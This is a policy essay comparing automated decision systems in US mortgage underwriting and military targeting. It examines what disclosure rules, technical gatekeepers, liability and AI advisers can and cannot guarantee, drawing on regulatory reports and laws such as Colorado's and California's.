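# AI in mortgage approval and defence: what disclosure and technical oversight can and cannot guarantee

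## Automated decisions in lending and defence, and the people who adopt them

Automated decision-making is the use of software to make decisions about people, or to prepare decisions that a person then makes. US mortgage lenders have relied on it for about thirty years. Armed forces use it to sort data from cameras, radars and other sensors, and to propose targets. Both uses involve consequential decisions, meaning those that change a person's access to something important, such as a home loan, or put life at risk.

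Adopters, the people or bodies that decide to use a system, usually lack the means to judge it technically. A head of lending or a general relies on the word of its developers, a vendor or specialists on the staff. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports on a survey of 118 firms by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority. Of the firms using AI or planning to, 46% reported only a partial understanding of the AI they used and 34% a complete one, largely because some models came from outside suppliers. The 34% is probably too high, since a firm that misunderstands a model may well not know it. Adoption has since risen from 75% in 2024 to 86%, according to Jakubowski (2026), in *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption*. Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial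 firms*, reports that outside suppliers' AI now appears in 53% of the systems with the highest stakes for the firm.

One response is disclosure, which means giving information about a system to buyers, regulators, the public or the people it affects. Another is to appoint technical gatekeepers, people or bodies that must examine a system before it is used and can delay, limit or refuse its use. What either can achieve depends on how the systems work, who has the relevant knowledge, and what counts as a guarantee.

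### One mortgage application

A couple applying for a home loan in the United States might go to a nonbank lender, the kind of firm that makes most American mortgages, and upload their pay slips, tax returns and bank statements. Software then extracts details of their income and employment and passes a summary to the underwriter, who judges the risk of the loan. GAO's *Property Technology for Homebuying* (2025), a study by the audit arm of the US Congress, lists faster document review among the main attractions of AI for lenders. Older tools pick out printed fields, while newer ones run on language models, a form of generative AI that produces text, and can also answer a loan officer's questions about the file or draft a letter.

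Generative AI is common in the work around lending decisions but, on the evidence so far, much rarer in the decisions themselves. *Mortgage brokers embrace AI but seek better tools, training* (National Mortgage News) reports a survey of mortgage brokers, who arrange loans but do not grant them. It found that 76.5% used general tools such as ChatGPT or Claude, while 26% used AI-backed products for underwriting or checking income. Lenders were more cautious. *Many Lenders Starting Slow With AI Adoption* (Ivey, 2025) found AI use normal across the industry but many lenders hesitant to rely on it for making new loans. By July 2026, however, *The Housing Market Hands More Decisions to AI* (PYMNTS, 2026) described AI agents, programs that carry out a series of tasks on their own, moving deeper into the mortgage process.

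Next the lender obtains the couple's credit reports and scores. A credit score is a three-digit number from a statistical model, a formula that analysts fit to the records of past borrowers. The scoring models used in US mortgage lending use data from three companies, Equifax, TransUnion and Experian (Fannie Mae, *There's More to Mortgages than Credit Scores*, 2026).

The lender then enters the application into an automated underwriting system, usually Fannie Mae's Desktop Underwriter or Freddie Mac's Loan Product Advisor. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders and guarantee payment to the investors who hold them. Nonbank lenders sell most of their loans to these two companies, so a lender may well decline a loan that neither would buy.

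These systems apply some fixed rules. For example, a loan can go ahead without an appraisal only if the home is of an eligible type, such as a primary residence, and the loan is below 90% of the home's value. But the core of Desktop Underwriter is a statistical model, which Fannie Mae's analysts fit to data on how past loans performed. The model estimates the risk of a new loan from the borrower's credit history, debts and savings, the terms of the loan, and the property. It does not use the borrower's credit score. According to Fannie Mae's *Desktop Underwriter Credit Risk Assessment Updates*, the company also dropped its minimum credit score in November 2025, although most of the loans it buys must still have a score.

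Schwartz and Threadgill (2024) report in *Enhancing the Credit Risk Assessment to Provide Greater Certainty in Lending* that, among applicants with identical ratios of debt to income, those who had student loans alongside car, card and mortgage debts tended to perform better than those without student loans. Version 12.0 of Desktop Underwriter picks up this correlation and therefore tends to favour borrowers whose debts include a larger share of student loans. A loan officer would be unlikely to have written that rule, and the correlation comes with no explanation.

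If the system recommends "Approve/Eligible", the loan meets the conditions for sale to Fannie Mae; "Approve/Ineligible" and "Refer with Caution" leave the lender without that assurance. The recommendation depends on both the applicant and the threshold Fannie Mae sets. Fannie Mae adjusted that threshold in April 2020 because of the pandemic, and again in 2022 and 2023 because of worries about the housing market, then lifted some of the restrictions with version 12.0. The same couple with the same papers could therefore have received different recommendations in different years. Schwartz and Threadgill expected up to four updates a year from 2025, compared with one or two before, so any version under review would soon be replaced.

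GAO reports that neither company's system uses AI to decide whether a loan is eligible, but that some of the inputs come from machine learning, in which software finds patterns in data. Freddie Mac's system, for instance, has used machine learning to summarise credit information since 2023. A disclosure duty that applied only to "AI" in this sense could cover a tool that reads pay slips but leave out the model that sorts much of the American mortgage market, which matters more to the couple.

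Lenders also need an estimate of the home's value. An automated valuation model produces one from past sales, comparable properties and location, and both companies' models have included machine learning for several years. Most lenders still order a human appraisal for a purchase, and only about 10 to 15% of new purchase loans that reach the two companies have qualified for an appraisal waiver. One vendor told GAO that its models cannot value roughly 15% of US homes because those homes are too unusual or remote.

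The lender makes the final decision. It may add its own criteria and may also use a private underwriting system. GAO found that AI was not widely used for the credit decision itself. Desktop Underwriter is a decision-support system, software that ranks, flags or recommends while a person or firm formally decides.

### From sensor data to a recommended target

Armed forces publish much less about their systems, but a typical sequence is similar. A drone films a road. A computer-vision model trained on labelled images marks an object in the video as a military truck and gives it a score of, say, 0.87. That score can be read as an 87% chance of being right only if someone has checked such scores against the truth on similar footage. Other software matches the detection with radar tracks, intercepted signals and older intelligence records, using both fixed rules and statistical estimates. Another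 program ranks the possible targets by importance, urgency and the weapons within reach. A language model may condense the intelligence reports into a paragraph. An analyst checks the result, a legal adviser may consider the expected harm to civilians, and a commander approves or rejects the strike.

Errors can enter at any of these connections. The vision model may identify a building correctly while the database entry on who uses it is years old. The commander, who receives a marked map and a short summary, has little chance of noticing the error.

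Once someone activates an autonomous weapon, it selects and engages targets itself. The boundary between autonomous and other weapons is less sharp than this definition suggests. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, traces how aiming has moved from operator to machine. The Norden bombsight of the Second World War calculated the release point for a bombardier. Laser-guided bombs in Vietnam followed a spot that an operator held on the target, and the guidance kits of the late 1990s needed only coordinates. With the target-recognition software now in development, the operator defines a set of targets and a "kill box", the area in which the weapon may strike. The operator has then described the targets, but perhaps nobody has looked at the particular object that the weapon hits.

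Kahn argues that attention to autonomy is misplaced, because even the most autonomous systems mostly work in teams with people, and the serious danger is that people rely on them too much. This is a good reason not to treat decision support as the safe category, since a commander who approves whatever appears on the screen has effectively delegated the choice. The distinction still matters for a gatekeeper, however, because decision support lets someone refuse each individual case, whereas with an autonomous weapon a unit may have to complete every check before launch.

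### Who chooses, who builds, who operates, who bears the result

In the couple's case, Fannie Mae builds the main model. The lender's management chooses to use it, though a firm that depends on selling loans to Fannie Mae has little choice. A loan officer enters the data and reads the recommendation. The couple bear the consequences of a refusal, but if the lender approves the loan and they stop paying, much of the loss can fall on Fannie Mae, which has guaranteed the payments to investors.

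This split affects how the builder measures success. Schwartz and Threadgill report two measures for version 12.0. Its ability to rank riskier loans below safer ones improved by 14%, and the match between its predictions and the actual level of credit problems improved about 4.5-fold. Both measures concern loans that go wrong, and neither directly counts applicants whom the lender turned away but who would have repaid. Fannie Mae has some interest in those applicants getting loans, since it earns fees on the loans it guarantees, but the applicants have a much greater interest.

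Legal responsibility also does not depend on who understands the technology. A US lender that refuses credit must send the applicant an adverse action notice giving specific reasons. Officials at the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which regulates Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, told GAO that the two companies generally do not count as creditors, so they do not have to send one. The lender must therefore explain a decision that may rest on a model it did not build. Large lenders may test a vendor's product themselves, while smaller ones may rely on the vendor to do it. Peter Idziak, a lawyer who advises mortgage companies, says in Sexton's *Bank regulators ramp up AI scrutiny in lending and underwriting* (2026) that brokers are still responsible for what a vendor's underwriting tool does.

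In defence, a procurement office typically chooses the system, a contractor builds it, and analysts and commanders use it. The consequences fall on people in the strike area and on soldiers left exposed by a missed threat. Kahn expects militaries to hold commanders and operators responsible for accidents, much as they do when a ship runs aground. That rule is workable, but it blames people who may have had little say in the system's design or purchase.

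### Four kinds of guarantee

When a vendor or an official says that a system is safe, fair or reliable, the assurance can rest on four quite different things.

A proof shows that a property holds for every input, given stated assumptions. Suppose a lender scores applicants by the formula 4 × income − 9 × debt payments, both in thousands of dollars. An extra thousand dollars of income always adds 4 points, so a higher income can never lower any applicant's score. The proof does not establish that the income figure is true or that the score predicts repayment.

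A statistical bound uses a random sample to put an upper limit on an error rate. Suppose a tester draws 300 pay slips at random and the document reader makes no mistakes on them. If its true error rate were *p*, the chance of this result would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which falls below 5% once *p* exceeds about 1%. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is at most about 1%. This bound holds for pay slips from the same source as the sample. It no longer applies under distribution shift, which occurs when the cases in use differ from those in the test, for example after a big local employer redesigns its pay slips.

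Evidence of procedure shows that somebody carried out a required step. Fannie Mae's *Governance framework on use of artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026) requires lenders that use AI to have written policies, name an owner who reviews them at least once a year, and hold vendors to standards no less protective. Freddie Mac's rules took effect in March 2026, according to ABA Banking Journal (2025). A lender can meet all of these requirements with a poor model, so a file of signed policies does not show an adopter whether the system works.

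A legal remedy lets someone obtain correction, compensation or a penalty after something has gone wrong. Ten housing organisations challenged the property platform Redfin for withholding services from homes below a minimum price, alleging that the policy could perpetuate racial segregation. In a 2022 settlement, Redfin agreed to end the policy. Such remedies depend on somebody noticing the harm, which is hard when, for example, an algorithm never shows a family an advertisement that other families receive.

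### How the two domains differ

American lenders handle millions of mortgage applications, and two companies' systems dominate the market, so statistical bounds are easy to obtain. Lowering the bound in the pay-slip example from 1% to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean cases instead of 300, and a large lender has that many in its files. In defence, 3,000 independent, verified images of one type of vehicle in one kind of terrain are much harder to collect, and an opponent has a strong incentive to change how the vehicles look.

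Lending and defence differ less in how fast their software runs than in how much time people have to review its output. A valuation model takes seconds where an appraisal can take more than a week, but a house purchase is slow anyway, so a second look at a doubtful file adds little delay. A strike on a fixed building may also leave days for review, but a moving target may leave minutes, and an incoming missile less than that. Any safeguard that depends on careful reading therefore weakens when the pressure is greatest.

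Lending and defence both involve secrecy, but for different reasons. One vendor told GAO that it shares its valuation methods with clients only under nondisclosure agreements. Still, a refused borrower has a right to be told the reasons, and Fannie Mae publishes a list of the factors its model considers. A military that publicly explained its target recognition would show opponents how to evade it, and the people under attack receive no notice. Militaries can still scrutinise their systems strictly in private. Kahn thinks they could do this better than the commercial sector because they control training, testing and doctrine so closely. However, outsiders have little means of confirming that they do.

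Most lending errors are at least partly reversible because a couple refused a mortgage can apply to another lender, although that lender may well use the same system. A death in a military strike cannot be reversed, even if the family is compensated.

Lenders learn over the years whether borrowers repay, and Fannie Mae feeds that record back into its model. But the record covers only the loans that lenders made. A lender that refuses an applicant does not find out whether they would have kept up the payments, so the data analysts use to build the next version contains almost no evidence of wrongful refusals. Military records have a similar gap, because when a commander rejects a recommended target, often nobody learns what the object was. Even when the strike goes ahead, later images may show that the building fell without showing who was inside, and the blast may have destroyed the evidence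 that could settle whether the recommendation was right.

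## The case for technical gatekeepers and the objections to it

The case for technical gatekeepers has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Adopters mostly cannot judge the system themselves.
2. Vendors know more about it than adopters do, and they gain from a sale.
3. Many of the errors fall on third parties, who had no part in the choice.
4. Disclosure alone does not help a person who cannot interpret it.
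5. So somebody competent must examine the system before use and be able to refuse it.

All four premises hold only in part, and the exceptions help to show where a gatekeeper is worth having.

### How far the premises hold

Part of the adopter's difficulty comes from how developers build these systems. *De-Risking Automated Decisions* (Caetano, Davis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank deciding which loans to approve. Traditionally, managers write the rules and staff apply them with some common sense. With machine learning, managers state an objective, such as long-term profit, developers turn it into something a computer can maximise, and the software derives the rules from past customers' records. Managers may not be used to stating objectives so exactly, and may know too little to instruct the developers. The resulting rules can also be unreadable, so managers may not be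 able to tell from them that they asked for the wrong thing.

Still, people often judge products without understanding how they work. A manager who cannot explain how a document reader works can have clerks compare its output with 300 pay slips, because the right answer is printed on the paper. This check fails when the right answer is known only years later, as with a mortgage, or never, as with an applicant the lender refused. Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2025), in *Integrators at War*, discuss an extreme case, AI advice to leaders on whether to go to war. Nobody can find out what would have happened had the leaders chosen otherwise, so bad advice may never come to light. Adopters therefore need more help with tools that make predictions about borrowers or enemies than with clerical tools.

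A tool sold to American hospitals performed worse in an outside study than its vendor had claimed. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) describes how Epic, a large health technology company, released the tool in 2017 to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic claimed an AUC of between 0.76 and 0.83. The AUC, or area under the curve, is the chance that the tool scores a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis above a randomly chosen patient who does not, so guessing at random would score 0.5. In 2021 the outside study found an AUC of 0.63, which is 0.13 better than chance and at most half the margin Epic had claimed. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the tool within five years of its release. Epic may have reported its own results honestly, since a tool can do well on one set of records and badly in another hospital, but that would not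 have helped the buyers.

A vendor's interests do not always conflict with the adopter's. Fannie Mae's guarantees, for example, give it a strong reason to predict defaults well. Building a system in-house does not remove the problem either. Risk and compliance staff told Caetano and colleagues about tacit incentives to under-report risk inside organisations. A bank's own developers may also want their project to go ahead as much as a vendor's sales staff would.

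Different types of error also harm different people. Lenders and Fannie Mae lose money on bad loans and will probably investigate them, but they have little reason to look for wrongful refusals. Similarly, a missed threat endangers the commander's own troops, while a mistaken strike may kill strangers. Self-interest already gives some protection against bad loans and missed threats, so gatekeepers should concentrate on wrongful refusals and mistaken strikes.

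Even if Epic had disclosed the correct AUC in its brochure, a hospital manager would not have known how many cases of sepsis the tool would miss or how many false alarms the nurses would have to answer, since both depend on the score at which the hospital sets the alarm. Other people can interpret published information for an adopter, as the outside researchers did for Epic's tool, but their study came four years after the tool's release.

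Even if all the premises hold, a gatekeeper could do more harm than good. Reviews take time and money, and a reviewer may block a good system. Blocking it also hurts third parties. For example, a better credit model might have approved a couple whom the old one refused.

Suppose that 10% of proposed systems are bad and would each do 50 units of harm, while the rest would each do 10 units of good. A gatekeeper who blocks 60% of the bad systems prevents 0.1 × 0.6 × 50 = 3 units of harm per proposal. If the same gatekeeper wrongly blocks 10% of the good systems, the loss is 0.9 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.9 units. If each review also uses resources worth 1 unit, the net gain is 1.1 units. But a gatekeeper who cannot tell bad systems from good ones, and blocks 10% of each, prevents only 0.5 units of harm, for a net loss of 1.4. In this invented example, whether gatekeeping is worthwhile depends on how well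 the gatekeeper can identify bad systems. The case for gatekeepers is also stronger where a single error is very harmful or where one system handles millions of people.

### Four conditions for an effective gatekeeper

Suppose a lender wants to buy a model that estimates income from bank statements. The model is right about everyone except seasonal workers, such as fruit pickers, whose income it underestimates by half. They make up 2% of applicants, so the vendor can truthfully advertise 98% accuracy.

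The lender might give the review to an office manager who has every document and full power to stop the purchase but lacks technical competence. The manager reads "98%", thinks that is excellent and approves the purchase.

A statistician would know to break the figure down by type of work, but she lacks the access to do it because the vendor shows her only a demonstration on bank statements it chose.

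Even with the data, she may lack independence. If her bonus depends on launching the model by June, she could find the fault and record it as a minor limitation.

Finally, suppose her pay does not depend on the launch and she writes plainly that the model should not go live. She has no authority to block the launch, so the head of lending thanks her and goes ahead anyway.

The fruit pickers fare equally badly in all four versions. Meeting one condition especially well does not make up for the absence of another, so a brilliant statistician protects nobody if managers can ignore their advice. Bank model validators, the Pentagon's test office and auditors paid by the firms they audit meet the four conditions to differing degrees.

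Meeting all four still does not guarantee that a gatekeeper will find the fault. If the statistician checks 50 randomly chosen statements, the chance that none belongs to a seasonal worker is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. She could avoid this by including seasonal workers in her sample, but she would first have to think of them, as a loan officer in a farming town probably would.

### What a gatekeeper needs to know

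Carol Kuntz makes the military version of this point in *Help Wanted*, an essay from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington. She imagines a highly accurate algorithm for recognising enemy tanks, trained on data about Russian tanks. The algorithm should stay switched off, however good its mathematics, in an operation where a member of the US coalition is also using Russian tanks.

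Further technical testing would not reveal this problem, because the software still recognises Russian tanks well, but a Russian tank is no longer necessarily an enemy tank. An officer who knows which countries have joined the coalition can see the danger at once, while a computer scientist with all the code and test results may not. Competence therefore has to include both technical knowledge and knowledge of the setting in which people will use the system, and often no single person has both.

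Kuntz wants structured tools, such as a dashboard or a decision tree, to draw out and reconcile what soldiers and AI specialists know before a force adopts an algorithm. A decision tree covers only the questions its designers thought to include, though, so the officers who use it would still need some freedom to raise others. CSIS also recommends that algorithms for targeting and firing require explicit approval in the rules of engagement, the orders that govern the use of force. The secretary of defense approves these rules for each operation, which suits the tank example because a reviewer at the time of purchase could not have known who would join a coalition years later.

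Matthew Mittelsteadt, a computer scientist at the Mercatus Center, a research centre in Virginia, goes further, complaining that government already defers too much to technologists. *The Crisis of Technical Deference in AI Policy* (Mittelsteadt, 2023) counts 22 technologists, academic computer scientists and Silicon Valley executives among the 26 members of the White House's National AI Advisory Committee. His main example is a task force that Congress set up to study a shared computing resource for AI researchers. Congress required its 12 leaders to be technical experts, although the main question, whether the cost of computing keeps smaller players out, was economic. Their 104-page report described the proposed resource in detail and devoted two paragraphs to the problem it was meant to solve. Mittelsteadt says market research suggests that computing costs are mostly not a substantial barrier.

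The task force was designing a policy rather than checking whether a vendor's product works, and Mittelsteadt accepts that government needs more technical skill. His complaint applies to gatekeepers mainly when they go beyond establishing facts and make value judgements. A statistician can establish that a model wrongly refuses 3% of good applicants, but people who answer to the public or to the firm's owners should decide whether 3% is acceptable. However, removing the technical gatekeeper does not return that decision to them. Wang and colleagues point out that agencies buying automated decision systems often hand policy decisions to the developers without realising it. It seems better for accountable officials to set the error limit in advance and for the gatekeeper to refuse any system that exceeds it.

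### The integrator between developers and commanders

Many organisations already have someone who works between the people who build a system and the people who use it. Müller and colleagues call this person the integrator. They write about AI that would do the work of senior analysts in decisions to go to war, but the role exists wherever an established organisation adopts a complicated system. An integrator helps users and developers agree on what the system should do, checks that the data suit the purpose, and fits the tested model into the existing chain of decisions. The integrator also trains users to interpret the output and plans for a shutdown.

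Developers in these projects often know little about politics or military work, and users often have little technical training. Müller and colleagues use the Japanese navy's codes in the Second World War to show the problems this gap can cause. The Japanese repeatedly used the codeword "AF" for one location. American codebreakers suspected it meant Midway, so they broadcast a false message about a water shortage there, and the Japanese soon reported that AF was running low on water. A reviewer who had examined only the cipher would have missed this weakness, which lay in how people used the cipher.

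An integrator has unusually good access and, ideally, both kinds of competence, but independence and authority are harder to secure. Integrators may rank far below the politicians and generals they serve, and may therefore keep quiet about a risk. Leaders can overrule them or, if they are outside consultants, dismiss them. With only a handful of very senior users, integrators also cannot run some ordinary tests, such as giving two large groups different versions of a screen and comparing the results.

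Müller and colleagues propose mandatory training, regular discussions between integrators and users, minimum standards for the role, and contracts that reflect its importance. These measures would make it easier for an integrator to speak up, but would not enable one to refuse a system. Müller and colleagues note that integrators do have some bargaining power, because nobody can install the system without them. However, a person hired to make a system work is also badly placed to conclude that nobody should use it. The paper's case rests on reasoning and historical examples, not a study of working integrators, so how often they stay silent is unknown.

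### Leaving it to liability and ordinary buying

A simpler policy would be to let adopters choose and make them pay for any harm. If a lender had to compensate every applicant it wrongly refused, it would have good reason to hire the statistician of its own accord and listen to her. Buyers can also protect themselves by running a pilot, writing a performance target into the contract and withholding payment if the product misses it. Organisations buy most complicated things this way, without permission from a special reviewer.

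In an online exchange, a clinical librarian with no programming background described helping to decide whether a large trust in Britain's National Health Service (NHS) adopts certain AI tools for research and for looking up medical evidence. Reading a few blog posts about language models had made the librarian, relatively speaking, the expert in the room. A more technical correspondent replied that established industries already handle this problem. The manager of a hospital, nuclear plant or aircraft factory waits until a company with a credible claim to expertise has convinced a cautious standards body, and then runs a pilot before adopting the technology. The correspondent was willing to accept that this might take another five or ten years.

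The librarian answered that the health service was not behaving this way. Doctors could use a chatbot on their phones without asking anyone. The library could choose "research support" tools on its own, much as it chose journals, and staff cuts had weakened its links with the clinicians it once consulted. The correspondent thought that in the United States good tools would then become official and bad ones would lead to malpractice suits, and advised the librarian to involve lawyers and compliance officers in any training or refuse to endorse it.

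This is one person's account, so it cannot show how common the situation is. But according to the NHS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) literacy for Healthcare Librarians*, evaluating AI tools requires criteria beyond those for ordinary software, so the task is a recognised part of the job. The sepsis tool is stronger evidence against the correspondent's view. The hospitals that bought it from Epic did, in a sense, rely on a company with a credible claim to expertise, but they lacked an independent check on its figures.

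Legal remedies such as liability do little when harm goes unnoticed, and refused borrowers rarely know that they would have repaid. People who do notice must still trace the harm to the system and be able to sue, and the family of someone killed in a foreign war usually has little practical chance of doing so. Firms also need to know what the law requires of them. British MPs have accused the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Treasury of exposing the public to "potentially serious harm" through their positions on AI. Maddock-Jones reports this criticism in *FCA, Treasury and BoE failing to manage AI risks to financial markets*, under a headline that firms have "little practical clarity". Replying to the MPs in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026) denies that the Bank is taking a "wait and see" approach.

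Ordinary procurement needs a buyer who can say what the product must do and change supplier if it fails. At roundtables with the Bank of England in February 2026, participants expected minimum standards for AI vendors to emerge over time but saw drawbacks in waiting. Several suggested that the Bank bring financial and technology firms together to agree on standards sooner. Some warned that changing supplier may become harder as AI agents spread through a firm's core processes. A lender that discovers a fault after two years may then find it cheaper to keep the faulty system than to replace it.

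Liability and good contracts are probably enough for a tool that sorts a lender's post, because the lender notices mistakes and pays for them. They give much less protection to a borrower who is refused a mortgage.

### Predictions that no review could justify

Wang and colleagues dispute a premise of technical review, that a good enough system would deserve approval, for what they call predictive optimization. This is the use of machine learning to predict something about a person's future, where the prediction determines a decision about them. They examined eight such uses, including loan decisions by Upstart, an American company that says it fully automates about three-quarters of its loans. They argue that these systems share seven flaws that better engineering cannot remove without giving up what made the approach attractive.

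Wang and colleagues imagine a state that abolishes the minimum driving age and licenses anyone who passes the driving test, if a model predicts that they are unlikely to have an accident. The state expects 15% fewer accidents among teenage drivers and 10% more licensed teenagers. But neighbourhood and wealth predict accidents, so poorer teenagers are less likely to get a licence, and some families move house to improve their children's scores. Rejected applicants cannot find out why they failed, and licensed teenagers take more risks because they believe that they are safe drivers. Most people would reject this scheme without asking for the model's error rate. Wang and colleagues think that many existing systems seem acceptable only because people have got used to them.

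Much of the dispute is about whether a good prediction leads to a good decision. Supporters of prediction, such as Kleinberg and colleagues, point to decisions like whether to carry an umbrella. Taking one does not affect the weather, so an accurate forecast is enough to decide. A loan is different, because the lender's response to a prediction can change the outcome. If a model marks a borrower as risky and the lender charges more interest, the higher payments make default more likely. A reviewer who compared predictions with outcomes would then rate the model highly, because the default appears to confirm the prediction, although the borrower might have repaid at the lower rate.

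The evidence against lending models is thinner than the general argument suggests. For Upstart, Wang and colleagues found concrete evidence of only one flaw, the limits on how accurately anyone can predict such outcomes, and partial or circumstantial evidence of the other six. They attribute such gaps partly to companies' secrecy. They also claim less than their title may suggest. In their 2023 draft, they called predictive optimization "presumptively illegitimate", which lets a developer rebut the presumption. In the abstract of the version published in 2024, they say instead that it fails "on its own terms", meaning it does not deliver the accuracy, fairness and efficiency its developers promise.

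A lender that gives up prediction has to decide some other way. Wang and colleagues suggest alternatives including fixed categories, simpler models that people can read, and lotteries among applicants who meet a minimum standard. A lottery may suit university places, but a home loan to someone who cannot repay it harms the borrower as well as the lender. Fixed rules are easier to contest, but they will refuse some people whom a good model would have approved. Wang and colleagues count the lack of a better alternative in a system's favour. They also think that a system needs more justification when the stakes are high and people lack a choice. Both conditions apply to mortgages, since most American lenders use one of two systems.

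The objection applies to less of the defence case. A program that labels a truck in a video does not predict anyone's future, but one that used machine learning to rate people by how likely they were to join an attack would clearly meet the definition.

Gatekeepers should therefore ask whether anyone should make this prediction at all before asking how accurate it is. Caetano and colleagues recommend the same order and supply a questionnaire on whether AI suits a given use. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston and Kawakami, 2022) also offers questions about whether the predictive task is legitimate and the data suitable. A gatekeeper who may reject only faulty versions of a product cannot act on a bad answer to such questions, so gatekeepers also need the authority to reject a product because of its purpose.

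### An AI system as the adopter's adviser

A small lender that cannot afford a statistician could use a language model to review the vendor's documents. The model could explain what an AUC is, point out that the vendor has not broken down its 98% accuracy by type of work, and draft questions for the vendor. Given the data, it could also run many of the tests. The lender would then have much of the technical competence it lacks, but it would still have to provide information about local circumstances such as the fruit harvest.

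Someone who cannot judge the vendor's system may also be unable to judge the adviser. A partial solution is to test the adviser on cases with known answers. A specialist could assemble documents for 20 systems with known faults, mixed with documents for sound ones. If the adviser found all 20 faults without wrongly flagging the sound systems, the lender could be 95% confident that the adviser misses at most about 14% of faults of that kind. The specialist would need to do this only occasionally, and many lenders could share the cost.

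The way AI output is presented can also affect whether people think experts are needed. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Why human expertise still matters in the age of AI certainty* (2026) describes research on two American planning organisations that used the same AI simulation to forecast how their regions would develop over 20 years. The researchers conducted 110 interviews and observed the work for more than 72 hours. At one organisation, planners showed the public detailed 3D graphics and spoke of what "will happen". People took the forecasts for reality and saw little need for the planners. At the other, planners limited the detail and used plainer charts, and people continued to rely on the planners' judgment. This evidence is limited, because the research compared only two organisations and the tool was a simulation rather than a chatbot. But a manager with a polished 30-page assessment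 from an AI adviser could well conclude, similarly, that no specialist needs to see it.

An AI adviser has access only to what the adopter can give it. If the vendor refuses to share its test data, the adviser must rely on the vendor's marketing material. AI might eventually help, because a vendor could let a program both sides have agreed on inspect its system and report only the findings, even if it would never let a rival's engineer in.

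An AI adviser has no bonus or career to compromise its independence, but its maker may have commercial interests, and it may share the weaknesses of the product under review. The clinical librarian reported that every tool evaluated so far was some version of ChatGPT with a medical or academic presentation. An adviser built on the same model as the product might well overlook the same errors. The adopter also controls the questions, so a manager who wants to launch can ask for the strongest reasons to approve, or keep rephrasing the request until the answer is favourable. Having somebody else set the questions and recording every answer would make this harder.

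The adviser has no authority of its own, since a head of lending can ignore it. A lender could give it some by forbidding any launch until a named person has answered each of its objections in writing. Whoever enforces that rule would then hold the power to refuse a launch, so the rule would change nothing if the head of lending could waive it.

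## Disclosure to the public, buyers and regulators

An AI adviser, like a human reviewer, can work only with the information it is given. Legislators have tried to get that information to applicants, buyers, regulators and the public, who each need quite different details. In the earlier example of the model that halves the income of seasonal workers, a fruit picker needs to know what income the lender used for her. The lender needs the error rate for each type of work, a regulator needs to know which other lenders bought the model, and a journalist first needs to know that such models exist. The statement "We use AI to assess applications" would help the journalist a little but would hardly help the others.

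### What applicants learn

People often do not know when AI affects them and their rights, according to *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights. Colorado will soon require companies to tell them. The state's first AI law, from 2024, would have made users of AI systems take steps to prevent discrimination. A federal court blocked its enforcement on 27 April 2026 (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026), and 17 days later the governor signed a narrower replacement that relies mainly on disclosure. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company x.AI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026).

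Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* requires a lender to tell applicants if an automated system will materially influence its decision. A prominent link near the application form is enough. If the lender then refuses the loan or offers much worse terms, it has 30 days to describe the decision and the system's role in plain language. It must also explain how to request the system's name, version and developer, and the kinds of personal data the system used. The lender can put all this in the adverse action notice that federal law already requires.

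A campaign group that collected such notices from many refused applicants might find that the same product appeared repeatedly. The fruit picker would gain less. She can correct inaccurate personal data, but not predictions or scores. Her bank statements are accurate, and the lender could argue that the income the model derived from them is a prediction. She can also ask for a human review, which the lender must provide "to the extent commercially reasonable", but she would first have to find out that the income figure was wrong.

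The act also does not cover tools that only summarise or organise information for a person to review. A lender might therefore not have to disclose a language model that summarises applications, even though an applicant could be refused because the summary left out their second job.

California's rules start on the same day and require a fuller notice in advance, including what role a human plays and how the business would decide if the person opted out of automation (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). But they have a different gap, since they apply only to decisions made without human involvement. A reviewer counts as involved if they can interpret the output, examine it along with other relevant information, and change the decision. A lender whose underwriters met this test would fall outside California's rules but could still fall under Colorado's.

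No specific British rule requires a mortgage lender to say that AI produced a figure. In 42BR's *Mortgage Lenders Beware*, the barrister Michael Grant argues that there is still a case for telling the borrower. When Grant renewed a mortgage, the lender put the loan at 67% of the home's value. Grant thought the valuation was at least £25,000 too low, challenged it, and learned that an automated AI system had produced it. A surveyor then valued the home at £25,000 more, which lowered the ratio to 65%. That implies the first valuation was only about 3% too low, but lenders often price loans by bands of this ratio, and Grant thought a correction might save about £100 a month.

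Grant bases the legal argument on the Financial Conduct Authority's mortgage rules, which require lenders to treat customers fairly and to communicate in a way that is clear, fair and not misleading. The loan-to-value ratio affects the terms of the loan, so a borrower who does not know how the lender arrived at it may be unable to make a fully informed decision. If the use of AI was material, and especially if it led to an error, failing to disclose it could breach the rules or even amount to misrepresentation. Grant cites no ruling that settles the point.

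The argument is reasonable, but the story suggests that other facts are more useful to disclose than the use of AI. Grant challenged the figure because it looked too low, and learned about the AI only afterwards. A human valuer can also be 3% out. Borrowers would probably benefit more from a notice with the estimated value, the typical error of such estimates, instructions for disputing them, and a statement that nobody had visited the home.

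### What buyers learn

Colorado's act also requires developers to give documentation to the businesses that use their systems. The documentation must cover the intended uses, the categories of training data, the known limitations and risks, and instructions for monitoring and human review. Developers must also report updates that are likely to affect a system's output. These reports would be useful to lenders that use Desktop Underwriter, which changes often, because they could repeat their own tests on each new version.

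The list does not expressly include error rates. It also covers only limitations the developer knows about, so a vendor that never tested its income model on seasonal workers would have nothing to report about them. Because a vendor that ran the test would have to disclose a poor result, the act gives vendors some reason not to test.

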